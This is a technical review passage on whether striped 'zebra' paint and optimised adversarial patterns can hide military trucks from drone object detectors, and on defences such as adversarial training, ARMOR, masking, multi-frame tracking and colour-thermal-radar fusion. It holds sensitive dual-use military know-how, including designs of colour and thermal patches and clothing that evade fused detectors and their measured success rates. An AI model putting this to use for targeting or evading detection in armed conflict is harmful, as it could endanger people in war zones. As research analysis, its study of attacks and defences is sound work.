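Russian military bloggers doubted that the paint works. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) quotes one who thought it unlikely to affect current software and another who pointed out that it is useless against a drone under manual control. A third channel reported that the chatbots Perplexity, Gemini and Grok recognised both the truck and the camouflage. The chatbot test is weak evidence, because a small network on a cheap drone has to find the truck in a wide view before it can be identified. Still, Fang and colleagues' edited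 images fooled similar multimodal models most of the time, so the stripes appear much less effective than an optimised design, at least against chatbots.

A Ukrainian drone commander, Mykola Kolesnyk, said the paint would not prevent strikes in any way, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says*. He gave no figures, and he would have reason to say this even if the paint worked. Charter 97 cites a count of more than 60 trucks burned on two southern highways in three weeks of May. A repeat count after the repainting would show an effect only if someone also knew how many striped and plain trucks had used the roads.

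### Unfamiliar or optimised

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes the trucks out of distribution, meaning that they no longer look like the network's training images. The reports do not suggest that anyone optimised the stripes against a detector. They may work simply because they are new, whereas an optimised pattern exploits the features that a particular network uses.

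Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, measured both effects on drone images of a car park. They took a YOLOv3 detector already trained to find cars in other aerial images and trained it further on images from the site. The table shows the detector's average score for the cars.

| Patch on the roof | Before training on the site | After training on the site |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.94 |
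| Random | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Optimised against the original detector | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Optimised against the retrained detector | – | 0.43 |

The random patch lowered the score by 0.12 before retraining and by 0.01 afterwards, although the training images contained no patches. After retraining, the optimised patch still lowered the score by 0.39, and a new patch computed against the retrained network lowered it by 0.51. Ordinary retraining therefore removed nearly all of the effect of unfamiliarity, but not the effect of optimisation. The comparison probably understates the effect of the stripes, because a roof patch leaves most of a car looking normal, while the striped paint also covers the cab and wheels.

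The pattern's effect also depends on distance. If the stripes are 25 cm wide, each spans about five pixels from 100 m and half a pixel from 1,000 m, with the pixel pitch and focal length from the first worked example. At the longer range the stripes merge, and the truck appears as a plain shape, lighter than an ordinary dark green truck. The pattern would then do little to confuse a network, and the lighter shade could stand out more against vegetation.

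The paint resembles the "dazzle" schemes that the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for ships in 1917. Those schemes made it harder for a submarine's crew to judge a ship's range, speed and heading, which they needed to aim a torpedo at where the ship would be minutes later. A drone that steers all the way to its target can correct such errors, so dazzle's record at sea is poor evidence of how well the paint would protect trucks.

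### How long new paint stays new

Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to have a short life. The detector's owner would have to retrain it on thousands of images of painted vehicles. The army could then change the paint, and the detector would need retraining again.

Thousands of images may be more than necessary if the detector can already recognize trucks. The car park set contained only 541 images, and Wang and colleagues used 780 for a second site. Stein and colleagues started from 360 photographs of military vehicles. Variety matters more than the number of images, since a minute of drone video contains over a thousand frames but may show only one striped truck on one stretch of road.

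Synthetic images can fill part of the gap, as they did when Stein and colleagues trained a detector to recognise netted vehicles. Stripes should be easier to imitate than nets, because they change a surface's colour but not its shape. Training only on synthetic images is riskier. When Yeghiazaryan and colleagues did this, their detectors performed much worse on real aerial photographs than detectors trained on real photographs.

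It is unclear how fast Ukraine can update its drones. Brave1's spokesman said that its developers are "continuously adapting" but declined to give specifics. Someone has to notice the new paint, collect and label images, train the network, check it for false alarms and load it onto drones that may already be with their crews. Copying software to a thousand drones is still much less work than painting a thousand trucks. To illustrate the effect of delay with an invented example, an army has 1,000 trucks and repaints 20 a day, and each repainted truck is completely protected until the enemy's update arrives. If the update takes 14 days, the army gets 2,100 protected truck-days, or 3.5% of the 60,000 truck-days in the first two months. If it takes 60 days, the share is 59%.

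An army could instead give every truck a different design. Newdick notes that it is unclear how hard endless variation would be to overcome. But developers can also vary the designs in training, by adding a new random pattern to a truck every time the program uses its picture. Paint then becomes a poor cue, and the network has to use the truck's outline and proportions. Variation should continue to hinder detection only if new designs differ in kind from those in training, and an army that paints by hand may run out of such designs.

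Retraining can also cause false alarms. Branka Marijan of the Canadian research group Project Ploughshares said in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage*, a repost of a France 24 report, that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag a similar logo on a civilian vehicle. But training a detector to ignore paint makes it harder to tell a military truck from a civilian one of the same make, because green paint and the letter Z help to distinguish them. Both kinds of truck use the roads where the Hornet searches for targets. The stripes could also backfire, because Newdick points out that nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, so developers could train a drone to look for them.

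### Training on the worst pattern

Against optimised patterns, the most direct defence is adversarial training. The program looks for the network weights w that solve

min over w of E[max over P of L(w, x, P)]

L is the detector's error on image x with pattern P, and E is the average over the training images. For each batch of images, the program first computes a pattern that makes the error as large as possible, as an attacker would, and then adjusts the detector's weights to reduce that error. If finding the pattern takes ten steps, training requires roughly eleven times as much computation as usual, but the finished detector runs as fast as before.

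*PBCAT* (2025) describes a version of retraining for printable patches and patterned clothing. Each object in the training images had a 50% chance of carrying an adversarial patch, so the network also trained on ordinary objects. The tests were digital and mainly covered the detection of people. The paper argues that digital tests are sufficient because attacks usually weaken in the real world, but Wang and colleagues found an exception. Their original detector's average score was 0.01 when the patch was printed and put on real cars, compared with 0.14 for the digital version. A retrained detector scored 0.38 and 0.36 respectively.

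Adversarial training can make a detector worse at finding ordinary objects. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier method that reduced average precision on unaltered images by 36%. Their own attempts at adversarial training, with only a few hundred images, were unstable and gave poor results with and without patches.

### Random patches and blacked-out backgrounds

ARMOR, the method Wang and colleagues developed for small datasets, trains a detector in three stages without searching for the worst pattern. The detector first learns from ordinary images of the site. In the second stage, the program blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes and puts a patch of random noise on each car, so that the detector has to rely on the car itself. Because the detector might then learn to report anything that isn't black, the third stage mixes full images back in.

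The main test used 843 images from the street that Du and colleagues had filmed, 780 for training and 63 for testing. The next table shows the results as the parts of the method are added one at a time. For the last two columns, the attacker had full knowledge of each detector.

| Training | Score, no patch | Score, attacker aware of defence | Average precision, attacker aware of defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
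| Images of the site | 0.89 | 0.11 | 27 |
| With artificial weather | 0.96 | 0.14 | 95 |
| With random patches as well | 0.96 | 0.25 | 92 |
| With a black-background stage as well | 0.81 | 0.59 | 30 |
| With the mixed stage as well (ARMOR) | 0.92 | 0.62 | 97 |

ARMOR has a much higher average score than filters and patch removal, which left scores of only 0.14 to 0.30 on the same images. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the detector still finds a car that scores 0.62 but misses one that scores 0.14.

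In average precision, however, the detector trained with artificial weather but no patches kept 95%, only two points less than ARMOR. It gave patched cars very low scores, but it scored almost everything else in the image even lower, so a lower threshold would have recovered most of these cars. Lowering the threshold works better in a street the detector has already seen than on unfamiliar ground, where more objects would score above it. Even so, part of ARMOR's advantage comes from keeping the threshold at 0.5.

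An attacker can also do better than the table shows. Wang and colleagues varied the attack in five ways, and the most effective version, starting from a random pattern, reduced ARMOR's average score to 0.48. ARMOR scored 0.71 on drone images of the car park against an attacker who knew the defence.

ARMOR's average score on real cars with the printed patch was 0.75. When the team filmed three palm-sized toy cars with motion blur, ARMOR scored 0.65 without patches, compared with 0.95 for the detector with ordinary training. With patches, the scores were 0.59 and 0.23. If the result holds for real vehicles, a drone crew using ARMOR to hunt trucks on a highway would be better protected against patches but worse at detecting ordinary moving trucks.

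ARMOR needs no extra computing after training. It also helped YOLOv11n, a network small enough for a cheap drone, which takes up 5 MB compared with 241 MB for YOLOv3. Against a patch computed on YOLOv3, YOLOv11n's average score was 0.68 with ARMOR and 0.55 with ordinary training.

### Filtering the image and masking the pattern

Some defences filter the image before detection instead of changing the detector. Smoothing blends each pixel with its neighbours, which weakens fine patterns but also blurs small vehicles. Fang and colleagues tested two filters on everyday photographs altered with their camouflage method. Each table cell gives the range across designs based on the vehicle's surroundings and designs based on a typical object.

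| Image | Faster R-CNN, average precision (%) | ViTDet, average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.6 | 91.4 |
| Altered | 15.0–16.6 | 12.5–19.2 |
| Altered, then denoised | 28.2–29.8 | 27.4–36.4 |
| Altered, then smoothed | 21.4–25.4 | 23.0–25.5 |

Fang and colleagues recovered 17% to 24% of the lost precision by denoising and 9% to 13% by smoothing. Filters do little against a printable pattern because its designers have already removed the fine detail. JPEG compression has the same weakness. In the street test by Wang and colleagues, it worked well against random noise but hardly helped against the smoother optimised patch.

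Randomised smoothing runs the detector on many noisy copies of a frame and combines the results. According to Wang and colleagues, it takes thousands of runs per frame, which makes it too slow for live video on a drone. In their test, it also lowered average precision to 72% when the patch was merely random.

Masking removes only the suspicious part of the image. PAD, a widely used method, searches for areas whose information content or compressibility differs from the rest of the picture and paints them black. In one street image from the tests by Wang and colleagues, PAD found one of two patches. The detector still missed the car whose patch PAD had covered, because the black rectangle also hid the roof. If a pattern covers an entire truck, masking the whole pattern removes the truck too.

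PAD also produces false alarms. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that PAD worked on the pedestrian images used to train it. On high-resolution street images, it often missed the patch or found only a small part, and it blacked out buildings behind pedestrians. The attack then succeeded about as often as before, or more often. NAPGuard, a detector trained to locate patches, had half the average precision on the street images that it had on the pedestrian images.

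An attacker who knows of a filter or mask can account for it when optimising the pattern. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares 11 defences against 13 attacks and finds that such adaptive attacks substantially bypass them, though defences with complex or random elements held up relatively well. The paper also shows that how accurately a defence finds the patch is a poor guide to how well it works, and recommends measuring whether the detector finds the attacked object.

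### Guarantees for part of the objects

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can hide a given object, whatever the attacker knows. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) divides the image with evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines. For each line, it blacks out one side and runs the detector on the other, then does the reverse. If the patch lies entirely on the black side, it cannot affect the result, and the detector has a fair chance of finding whatever part of the object remains. *ObjectSeeker* then merges duplicate boxes.

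On two collections of everyday photographs, the defence lowered average precision on ordinary images by only about one percentage point, but its guarantee covers only some objects. For a square patch that covers 1% of the image and may lie on the object, the proof holds for 12% to 27% of objects, depending on the detector, the photographs and whether the label must also be correct. For patches far from the object, it holds for 35% to 71%. The detector may still find the remaining objects, but the proof does not rule out a patch that hides them.

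Geometry explains the low figure. Suppose a 6 m truck has a 1.5 m square patch in the middle of its roof. Excluding the patch with a straight line across the truck leaves 2.25 m visible, so the network has to recognise the truck from 38% of its length. If the pattern covers the whole truck, no clean part remains.

Small vehicles are even harder to protect. Thirty vertical lines across a 1,280-pixel frame are about 41 pixels apart. With the camera in the worked example, a 6 m truck more than about 300 m away is narrower than that gap and may lie entirely between two lines. Every mask that removes the patch then also removes the truck. The proof also assumes a single patch in the image, but a convoy of patterned trucks would have several.

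With 30 lines in each direction, the detector has to process 120 half-images and the original for every frame. DetectorGuard, an older certified method, raises an alarm when it detects a possible attack. In the same tests, it raised false alarms on 1.4% to 5.2% of ordinary images. At 25 frames per second, this would mean one every one to three seconds on average, though they would probably come in bursts.

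### Looking for the pattern itself

A bold pattern can reveal a vehicle to a second detector that searches for patterns. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, pasted ten existing patches into satellite images and trained a network to find them. The network's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of objects found, was 0.999 out of a possible 1.

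That test used the same ten patches for training and testing. In a harder test, Van Etten computed 24 patches against a detector of cars, vans, trucks and buses in drone images, then trained a patch detector on ten of the 24.

| Target | F1 |
|---|---|
| Vehicles without patches | 0.55 |
| Vehicles with patches, mean of 24 designs | 0.38 |
| The ten patches used in training | 0.75 |
| Twelve of the new patches | 0.73 |
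| Two new black-and-white patches | 0.13 and 0.12 |

Twelve of the 14 new patches were nearly as easy to find as the familiar ones, and most patches were easier to find than the vehicles they were meant to hide. Larger and more opaque patches fooled the vehicle detector more often but were also easier to find. The two black-and-white designs escaped both detectors fairly well. Van Etten suspects that these designs differed too much from the mostly coloured training patches. The result supports the idea that varying a pattern protects it only when the new design differs in kind from earlier ones. It does not show that black-and-white trucks would escape detection, since a patch detector could be trained on pictures of them.

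These F1 scores come from images to which Van Etten had added patches, so they do not show how often the detector would mistake a tarpaulin, a roof marking or a market stall for a patch while a drone searches ordinary countryside. A second network of similar size would roughly double the computing for each frame, and an attacker who knows about it can optimise the pattern to lower both networks' scores.

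Newer results are less encouraging than the 0.999. Wang and colleagues tested two other patch-finding methods, SAC and Jedi, on their aerial images and found them about as weak as PAD. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) attributes slow progress partly to a lack of shared patch collections and warns that defences remain vulnerable to unfamiliar patches. The 2025 comparison of 11 defences provides a collection with 94 types of patch and 94,000 images, and training on it raised the average precision of existing defences by about 15%.

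### Several frames, and cues outside the paint

A drone records a vehicle from changing distances and angles, and a pattern has to work in nearly every frame. Woo and Lee recommend checking aerial video for consistency over time and searching vehicle surfaces for abnormal patterns.

Suppose a program reports a vehicle if the detector finds it in at least three of ten frames, and the results in different frames are independent. If a pattern makes the detector miss the truck in half of the frames, the program still reports it 94.5% of the time. If the detector misses it in 90% of frames, the program reports it only 7% of the time. An object that causes a false alarm in 5% of single frames would cause one in 1.2% of ten-frame groups. Real frames are not independent, because a shed that looks like a truck in one frame probably looks like one in the next, so combining frames would help less than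 these figures suggest.

Tracking should help most when the viewpoint changes. In simulation, the decal by Shrestha and colleagues lost most of its effect as altitude increased. A descending drone could therefore detect the vehicle from high up and keep track of its position after the pattern becomes effective at lower altitude. An attacker who expects this has to design for the least favourable distances and angles, as R-PGA does in simulation.

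*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) applies the idea to self-driving cars. The program compares the detections in each frame with those in an earlier one. If an object has vanished without explanation, the program traces which pixels caused the change and treats them as a possible patch. The method runs in real time, but it depends on an earlier detection, so it cannot help if the detector has never found the vehicle. On a drone, a vehicle can also disappear because a tree hides it or the camera turns.

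A program can detect a moving truck without recognising it as a truck, by aligning successive frames so that the ground stays still and marking whatever moves. Stripes do not prevent this, and their contrast may make the movement easier to detect. However, the method also detects civilian traffic, and it fails once the truck parks.

Shadows and wheel tracks can reveal a painted vehicle as well as a netted one, but none of the defences described here was tested with these cues. The strips that Du and colleagues laid beside cars worked by changing the surroundings, so a network that relies more on the ground gives an attacker another place to put a pattern. ARMOR reduces this reliance by hiding the background in training, and it kept an average score of 0.78 against such strips, compared with 0.21 to 0.66 for the other methods. A separate program for shadows and tracks could add that evidence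 without making the vehicle detector depend on it.

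## What combining colour, thermal and radar images achieves

Striped paint may confuse a colour detector but leaves the engine's heat visible, while a thermal cover may match the temperature of the ground but still show its edges and folds in a colour image. Fusion exploits these gaps by combining data from two or more bands into one detection decision. It clearly helps in tests on ordinary traffic, but there is much less evidence on vehicles under nets that work in several bands at once.

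### Where the bands come together

Software can merge the images, the features that a network computes from them, or the finished detections.

| What the software merges | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Images | A colour and a thermal image, aligned pixel by pixel | One picture or stack of channels, which a single detector processes |
| Features | The same two images, each with its own network branch | One set of features, from which the network predicts boxes |
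| Decisions | Boxes and scores from a separate detector for each band | One list of boxes |

*E2E-MFD* (2024) describes a network that blends a colour drone image with a thermal one and keeps only the brightness of the result. The output looks much like a thermal image with some detail from the colour image. A simpler method stacks the images as extra colour channels. Wang and colleagues, who built the drone dataset of camouflaged vehicles described earlier, did this with images from three cameras. They changed only the detector's first layer, which made the network about 0.26% larger.

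Fan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *EGM-Det*, merge features through a gate, a weight g between 0 and 1 that the network computes for each part of the image. In simplified form:

combined feature = g × colour feature + (1 − g) × thermal feature

Suppose an adversarial pattern cuts a truck's colour feature to 0.1, while its thermal feature is 0.8. If the gate weights the two equally (g = 0.5), the combined feature is 0.45. If it gives more weight to the colour image (g = 0.9), the combined feature is only 0.17, and the detector may miss a truck that the thermal camera recorded clearly.

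Merging decisions requires the least precise alignment, because two boxes can still overlap when the images are a few pixels apart. *Early versus Late RGB–Infrared Fusion for Counter-UAV Detection* (2026) recommends it for misaligned sensors or frames. Wang and colleagues accept a vehicle if at least two of their three cameras detect it, or if one camera detects it with a score above 0.75. They then average the matching boxes, giving higher-scoring boxes more weight.

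### When the bands miss the same vehicles

The benefit of a second band depends on whether it finds vehicles that the first one misses. Suppose, using the same invented figures as in the earlier example of an operator and a detector, that a colour and a thermal detector each miss 30% of vehicles independently. A system that accepts a detection from either band then misses 9% of vehicles, while a system that requires a detection from both bands misses 51%.

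Accepting either detection also adds false alarms. If each detector raises a false alarm in 5% of frames, independently of the other, the system does so in 9.75%. Requiring both to detect something in the same frame cuts the rate to 0.25%, and it would be lower still because the two boxes would also have to be in the same place.

The table adds two kinds of camouflage. Every vehicle has the colour pattern, which does not affect the thermal detector. Half of the vehicles also have the multispectral net. Each detector misses 55% of the vehicles with nets and 5% of those without, or 30% overall.

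| Case | Colour misses (%) | Thermal misses (%) | Missed if either detection counts (%) | Missed if both must agree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 30 | 30 | 9 | 51 |
| Colour pattern on every vehicle | 90 | 30 | 27 | 93 |
| Multispectral net on half the vehicles | 30 | 30 | 15 | 45 |

With the colour pattern, a system that accepts a detection from either band still finds 73% of the vehicles because the thermal detector works, although it misses three times as many as in the first case. A system that requires both bands to agree finds only 7%. Adding a second band to reduce false alarms can therefore make the system easier to fool.

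With the net, the two detectors' misses are no longer independent, because a vehicle that is hard to find in colour is likely to be hard to find in the thermal image too. The system misses 15% of all vehicles instead of 9%, although each detector's overall miss rate is unchanged. Among netted vehicles, it misses 30%. Distance and tree cover have a similar effect.

### Measured gains on traffic

Most tests use DroneVehicle, a public collection of 28,439 pairs of colour and infrared drone images. According to its original paper, *Drone-based RGB-Infrared Cross-Modality Vehicle Detection via Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (2020), 14,478 pairs show daytime scenes, 5,468 show lit scenes at night, and 8,493 show scenes with little or no light. Drones took many of the pairs from heights of 80, 100 or 120 m.

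Fan and colleagues retrained several published methods on a corrected version of the dataset. The table gives average precision for some of the five vehicle types and the mean over all five, including buses.

| Input and method | Car (%) | Freight car (%) | Truck (%) | Van (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 93.3 | 45.2 | 63.3 | 70.3 | 72.0 |
| Infrared only | 96.7 | 54.6 | 72.2 | 66.5 | 76.1 |
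| Both, features simply added | 97.4 | 67.9 | 81.3 | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| Both, ICAFusion | 97.9 | 70.6 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| Both, E2E-MFD | 88.6 | 48.2 | 60.1 | 65.1 | 67.9 |

Simply adding the features raised mean average precision seven points above infrared alone, and ICAFusion, the best method on this measure, raised it ten. Most of the gain probably came from telling similar vehicles apart. Average precision rose by 16 points for freight cars but by only 1.2 for cars, which make up about 85% of the labelled vehicles. A drone crew that only needs to know whether a vehicle is there would benefit less than the rise in the mean suggests.

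E2E-MFD scored below either single band, but it uses a different detector from the single-band tests, so merging the images may not explain the lower score. The choice of detector can matter a lot. In *UAVD-Mamba* (2025), for example, YOLOv11 scored 75.3% on the same dataset with colour images alone, almost as much as the 75.5% an older method scored with both bands.

Labelling also affects the results. Fan and colleagues' method scored 80.4% when trained and tested with the original labels and 85.6% with the corrected ones, a difference half as large as ICAFusion's gain over infrared. The original infrared images have about 48,000 more labelled vehicles than the colour images, because annotators could not make out some vehicles in the dark. *DGE-YOLO* (2025) uses the infrared labels for both bands, so vehicles hidden by darkness count as misses for the colour detector, but any vehicle labelled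 only in colour is left out of the test.

The DroneVehicle averages mix day and night. *Drone Object Detection Using RGB/IR Fusion* (2022) tests them separately, on 110 daytime and 160 night-time images of cars and people. Fusion beat colour alone and infrared alone in both sets. Colour beat infrared even at night, which the paper takes as a sign that the infrared detector needed more realistic training images. In a larger test on images of people in low light, Fan and colleagues found that infrared beat colour. Under the stricter rule for box overlap, average precision was 49.2% for colour, 62.8% for infrared and 64.2% for their fusion method. In the dark, adding colour to thermal images may therefore improve detection only slightly.

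The gains shrink as more bands are added. *Tri-Modal Fusion Transformers for UAV-based Object Detection* (2026) reports 83.4% for colour and thermal together, and only a modest further gain from adding an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of full frames.

None of this tests military camouflage, because the drivers in DroneVehicle were not trying to hide and their vehicles had ordinary paint, clear outlines and often warm engines.

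### Three cameras and camouflaged models

The dataset by Wang and colleagues comes closer, but its vehicles are scale models. The drone carried a thermal camera, a near-infrared camera with 25 narrow bands, and a camera that records the polarization of visible light. Smooth artificial surfaces can change this polarization. The table compares the best single camera with ways of combining all three.

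| Method | Average precision (%) | Vehicles found (%) | Reports that are correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarized visible light alone | 77.2 | 62 | 92 |
| Three images stacked | 78.3 | 64 | 92 |
| Features merged, three published methods | 73.4–77.1 | 49–68 | 84–97 |
| Decisions merged by agreement | 82.7 | 70 | 90 |
| Decisions merged, nearly all boxes kept | 38.8 | 71 | 40 |

Merging decisions by agreement worked best, reducing the miss rate from 38% to 30%. All three published methods for merging features scored slightly below the best single camera. Wang and colleagues blame poor alignment between the images, which would weaken feature merging most.

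The last row is a rough check on whether the three detectors miss vehicles independently. Separately, they missed 38%, 48% and 41% of the vehicles. If these misses were independent, all three would miss the same vehicle only 7.6% of the time, so keeping all their boxes should find about 92% of the vehicles. It found 71%, and most of the boxes were false. The detectors may have missed many of the same vehicles, for example because they were small or partly hidden. Some boxes may also have landed too far from the vehicle to count after the program transferred them from one camera's image to another's.

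The models differed in material as well as shape, which probably favoured fusion. A metal tank that was nearly invisible to the thermal camera could still show up in polarized light. A full-size vehicle under a good multispectral net might be faint in all three images. The dataset also has no uncovered models for comparison, so it cannot show how much fusion reduced the camouflage's effect.

### Patterns that act in two bands

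An attacker can also design for two bands. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, used sunlight to turn a printed colour pattern into a thermal one. Dark colours absorb more sunlight than light ones and become warmer. Their formula for surface temperature is

T = (αG ÷ (εσ) + T_air⁴)^¼

Here α is the share of sunlight the surface absorbs, G is the strength of the sunlight, ε is the emissivity and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. With sunlight of 800 W/m², air at 20 °C and an emissivity of 0.95, a black area absorbing 90% of the light would reach 106 °C, and a white one absorbing 20% would reach 46 °C. Real differences are much smaller because the air also cools the surface, which the formula leaves out. The method's main weakness is that the thermal pattern fades at night, when drone crews rely most on thermal cameras, because G is then zero and all the colours cool towards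 air temperature.

*MEC-Patch* avoids this by using materials of different emissivity, arranged in the rings and sectors of a dartboard. A genetic algorithm selects the materials, because a choice between them has no gradient. It balances the attack's success against the patch's size and how much its colours stand out. The paper assumes that emitted heat dominates the thermal image and leaves out reflections. This is a serious omission for a roof under a cold sky, as the example of aluminium film on a car showed. The paper also proposes coating polished aluminium to make it look dark while keeping its emissivity at about 0.15, since the emissivity of ordinary car paint is too high.

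A third design combines printed fabric and aluminium film in clothing. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) divided a shirt and trousers into squares 25 mm wide. Each square carries either a printed colour or film, so the film does not cover and dull the print.

| Design | Material | Test | Detectors | Success (%) | Control (%) |
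|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDUPatch | Printed foam board | Patches added to DroneVehicle images | Four, including YOLOv8 | 58–70 | 2–11 (random patch) |
| MEC-Patch | Metals, polymers and coatings | Patches added to DroneVehicle images | Five, including YOLOv11 | 64–82 | 2–11 (random patch) |
| Adversarial clothing | Fabric and aluminium film | Real people, 2–15 m away | Three that merge images, features or decisions | 74–79 | 15–20 (ordinary clothes) |

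The strongest physical evidence that fused detectors can be fooled comes from the adversarial clothing, which was tested with 5,220 image pairs of five volunteers. The detector that merged images missed 73.5% of the people wearing it, the one that merged features missed 76.5%, and the one that merged decisions missed 79.2%, so none of the three ways of merging the bands gave much protection. The clothing's reported success rates are these miss rates, which include people the detectors would have missed anyway. Random patterns of fabric and film had almost no effect.

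The same squares would not work on a truck seen from 100 m, where one pixel of the thermal camera in the earlier example covers 4.8 cm. A vehicle pattern would need much larger elements. The test also does not show how well such a pattern would work when seen from a drone.

### From edited images to roofs

Long and colleagues tested their boards on vehicles by fixing a board 1.2 m square to a car's roof and filming it with two types of DJI drone that carry colour and thermal cameras. Two boards worked at distances of up to 90 m and a third at up to 100 m, from the front, side and rear. The boards stopped working when the vehicle was turned more than 50° or 60° relative to the camera. The researchers counted the car as undetected if its score was below 0.5, and they report the ranges in which the boards worked rather than a miss rate for each distance.

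The paper also compares the optimised pattern with single-colour boards. The plain boards fooled the colour detector 3% to 6% of the time and the thermal detector 5% to 11% of the time, while the optimised board fooled them 71.5% and 75.6% of the time. The paper presents this as a real-world test, but it reports the same two figures for YOLOv5 on edited images, 71.5% at the usual threshold and 75.6% at a threshold of 0.7, so it is unclear whether they come from real boards.

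On edited images from the team's own dataset, the pattern made YOLOv5 miss 69.2% of vehicles in colour and 73.8% in infrared. From these figures alone, the share missed in both bands could be anywhere from 43% to 69%, depending on how many of the same vehicles were missed each time. A drone that accepts a detection from either band would still find the remaining 31% to 57%.

MEC-Patch has no physical test of this kind. In simulated scenes that included snow, desert and a city at night, its success rate was 54% to 59%, lower than on DroneVehicle. A crew would also have to cut and join pieces of metal, polymer and other materials, which is harder than printing a board.

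### Attacking the fusion itself

The detectors that Long and colleagues attacked are standard networks without a special fusion stage. In *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026) tested CDUPatch, a method that designs patterns for both bands, on two networks that merge features, C2Former and COMO. Fusion did not stop the attack, which succeeded on edited DroneVehicle images 57% of the time against C2Former and 55% against COMO. A random patch succeeded 3% of the time against COMO.

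Their own attack, CamoShift, succeeded 87% and 64% of the time. It adds a patch that resembles rust, mud or another natural texture, and shifts the vehicle's thermal image out of line with the colour image. Against COMO, the patch alone succeeded 44% of the time. Adding the shift raised this to 60%, and further tuning raised it to 64%.

A crew on the ground could not carry out the full attack, because it requires shifting the vehicle's thermal image, which paint cannot do. The shift represents a timing difference between the drone's two cameras. The result is more useful as a warning to the drone's designers, because their cameras can produce the same mismatch by accident.

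An attack that works against fused detectors also does not always work against separate ones. The clothing patterns that Zhu, Zeng and colleagues computed against fused networks succeeded at most 1% of the time in simulation against separate YOLOv11 detectors for the two bands, but 49% to 92% of the time against another pair of separate detectors. One pattern computed against all of their main networks together succeeded at least 96% of the time against each, so a designer who doesn't know how the drone merges its bands can prepare for several possibilities.

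### Misaligned cameras

Two cameras on a drone have different lenses and may not take their pictures at the same moment. A small angular error between them matters much more at long range. If the cameras point 0.1° apart, their images are offset by 17 cm on the ground from 100 m and by 1.75 m from 1,000 m. If the offset runs across the width of a 2.5 m wide truck, the boxes around the truck in the two images overlap by 87% from 100 m but only 18% from 1,000 m, measured as shared area divided by total area.

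Movement has a similar effect. If one camera records a thirtieth of a second after the other, a truck driving at 15 m/s moves 50 cm between the two images, or about ten pixels at 100 m with the camera in the earlier example. *LER-YOLO* (2026), a paper on detecting small flying drones, warns that a shift of a few pixels can separate a tiny target's visible and infrared responses.

Software can shift one image to align it with the other, but a single correction may not work for the whole scene. *Alignment-Aware and Reliability-Gated Multimodal Fusion for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) reports that alignment often succeeded for one drone while other objects remained misaligned.

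Wang and colleagues transfer only the boxes between cameras, using a fixed geometric conversion measured in advance. If a box is smaller than the area over which it might be misplaced, the program enlarges it on every side so that it can still overlap its counterpart. Without this step, average precision fell from 82.7% to 26.0%, far below that of any single camera. However, enlarged boxes are more likely to be matched to a neighbouring vehicle when vehicles park close together.

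### When one band misleads the system

At night, adding a colour camera can make detection worse. The original DroneVehicle paper reports that the colour branch of a fused detector produces many false vehicle detections in the dark, sometimes with high scores. The paper's remedy is to multiply the colour scores by a measure of image brightness. With a brightness weight of 0.2, a false box's score drops from 0.9 to 0.18, while a real vehicle's thermal score of 0.7 stays the same. On the whole dataset, this raised average precision from 63.3% to 64.0%, with buses gaining six points and cars losing two.

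Thermal images also become less useful twice a day, when many objects pass through the same temperature as their background. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) reports tests on flying drones, in which thermal images usually gave better results than colour. In one set where the target's heat blended into the background, colour scored 0.688 and thermal 0.657 on the paper's accuracy measure. Thermal scored higher again in a set with more severe blending, so a simple rule about which band to favour would sometimes be wrong.

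A fused network can also come to depend on one band. *Learning A Robust RGB-Thermal Detector for Extreme Modality Imbalance* (2025) found that most detectors that combine colour and thermal images rely mainly on the thermal image. In one example where the thermal image was missing, two detectors detected none of the pedestrians. A thermal cover could similarly cause such a network to miss a vehicle, even one clearly visible in the colour image.

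Weights based on image quality do not solve the problem of adversarial patterns. In bright sunlight, a patterned truck produces a sharp, well-exposed colour image, so a colour weight based on brightness stays high. The gate in EGM-Det uses local detail as one of its inputs, and a busy pattern has plenty of detail. It is unknown whether the gate would then favour the misleading colour features, because ordinary traffic images contain no such patterns.

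Keeping a separate detector for each band offers some protection. If the thermal detector reports a warm, truck-sized object where the colour detector finds nothing in daylight, the program can show it to an operator instead of averaging the two results and losing the detection. Sun-heated roofs and rocks would also cause false alarms.

### Radar

Radar adds information that paint colour and engine heat don't affect, and some radar waves pass through a net. How much it adds depends on the net. In the Swedish outdoor test described earlier, a small reflector under the better net could pass for rough ground, but a large one still stood out. The test measured echo strength, so it doesn't show how often a drone's radar would detect a netted vehicle. Larsson and Jersblad used a ground-based radar because it makes trials simpler and measures camouflage more accurately than an airborne one.

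Brotzer, Henke and Guillaume (2022), in *A GPS Moving Baseline Navigation System on a SAR Drone*, put an imaging radar on a drone. They flew it over covered reflectors to study whether it could detect them and how much the cover weakened their echoes. Much of their work went into navigation, because combining echoes from many points requires knowing the antenna's path to within a fraction of the wavelength (3 cm at 10 GHz). Wind can easily push a small drone off course by more than that. Reflectors are simpler targets than a vehicle, whose echo changes whenever it turns.

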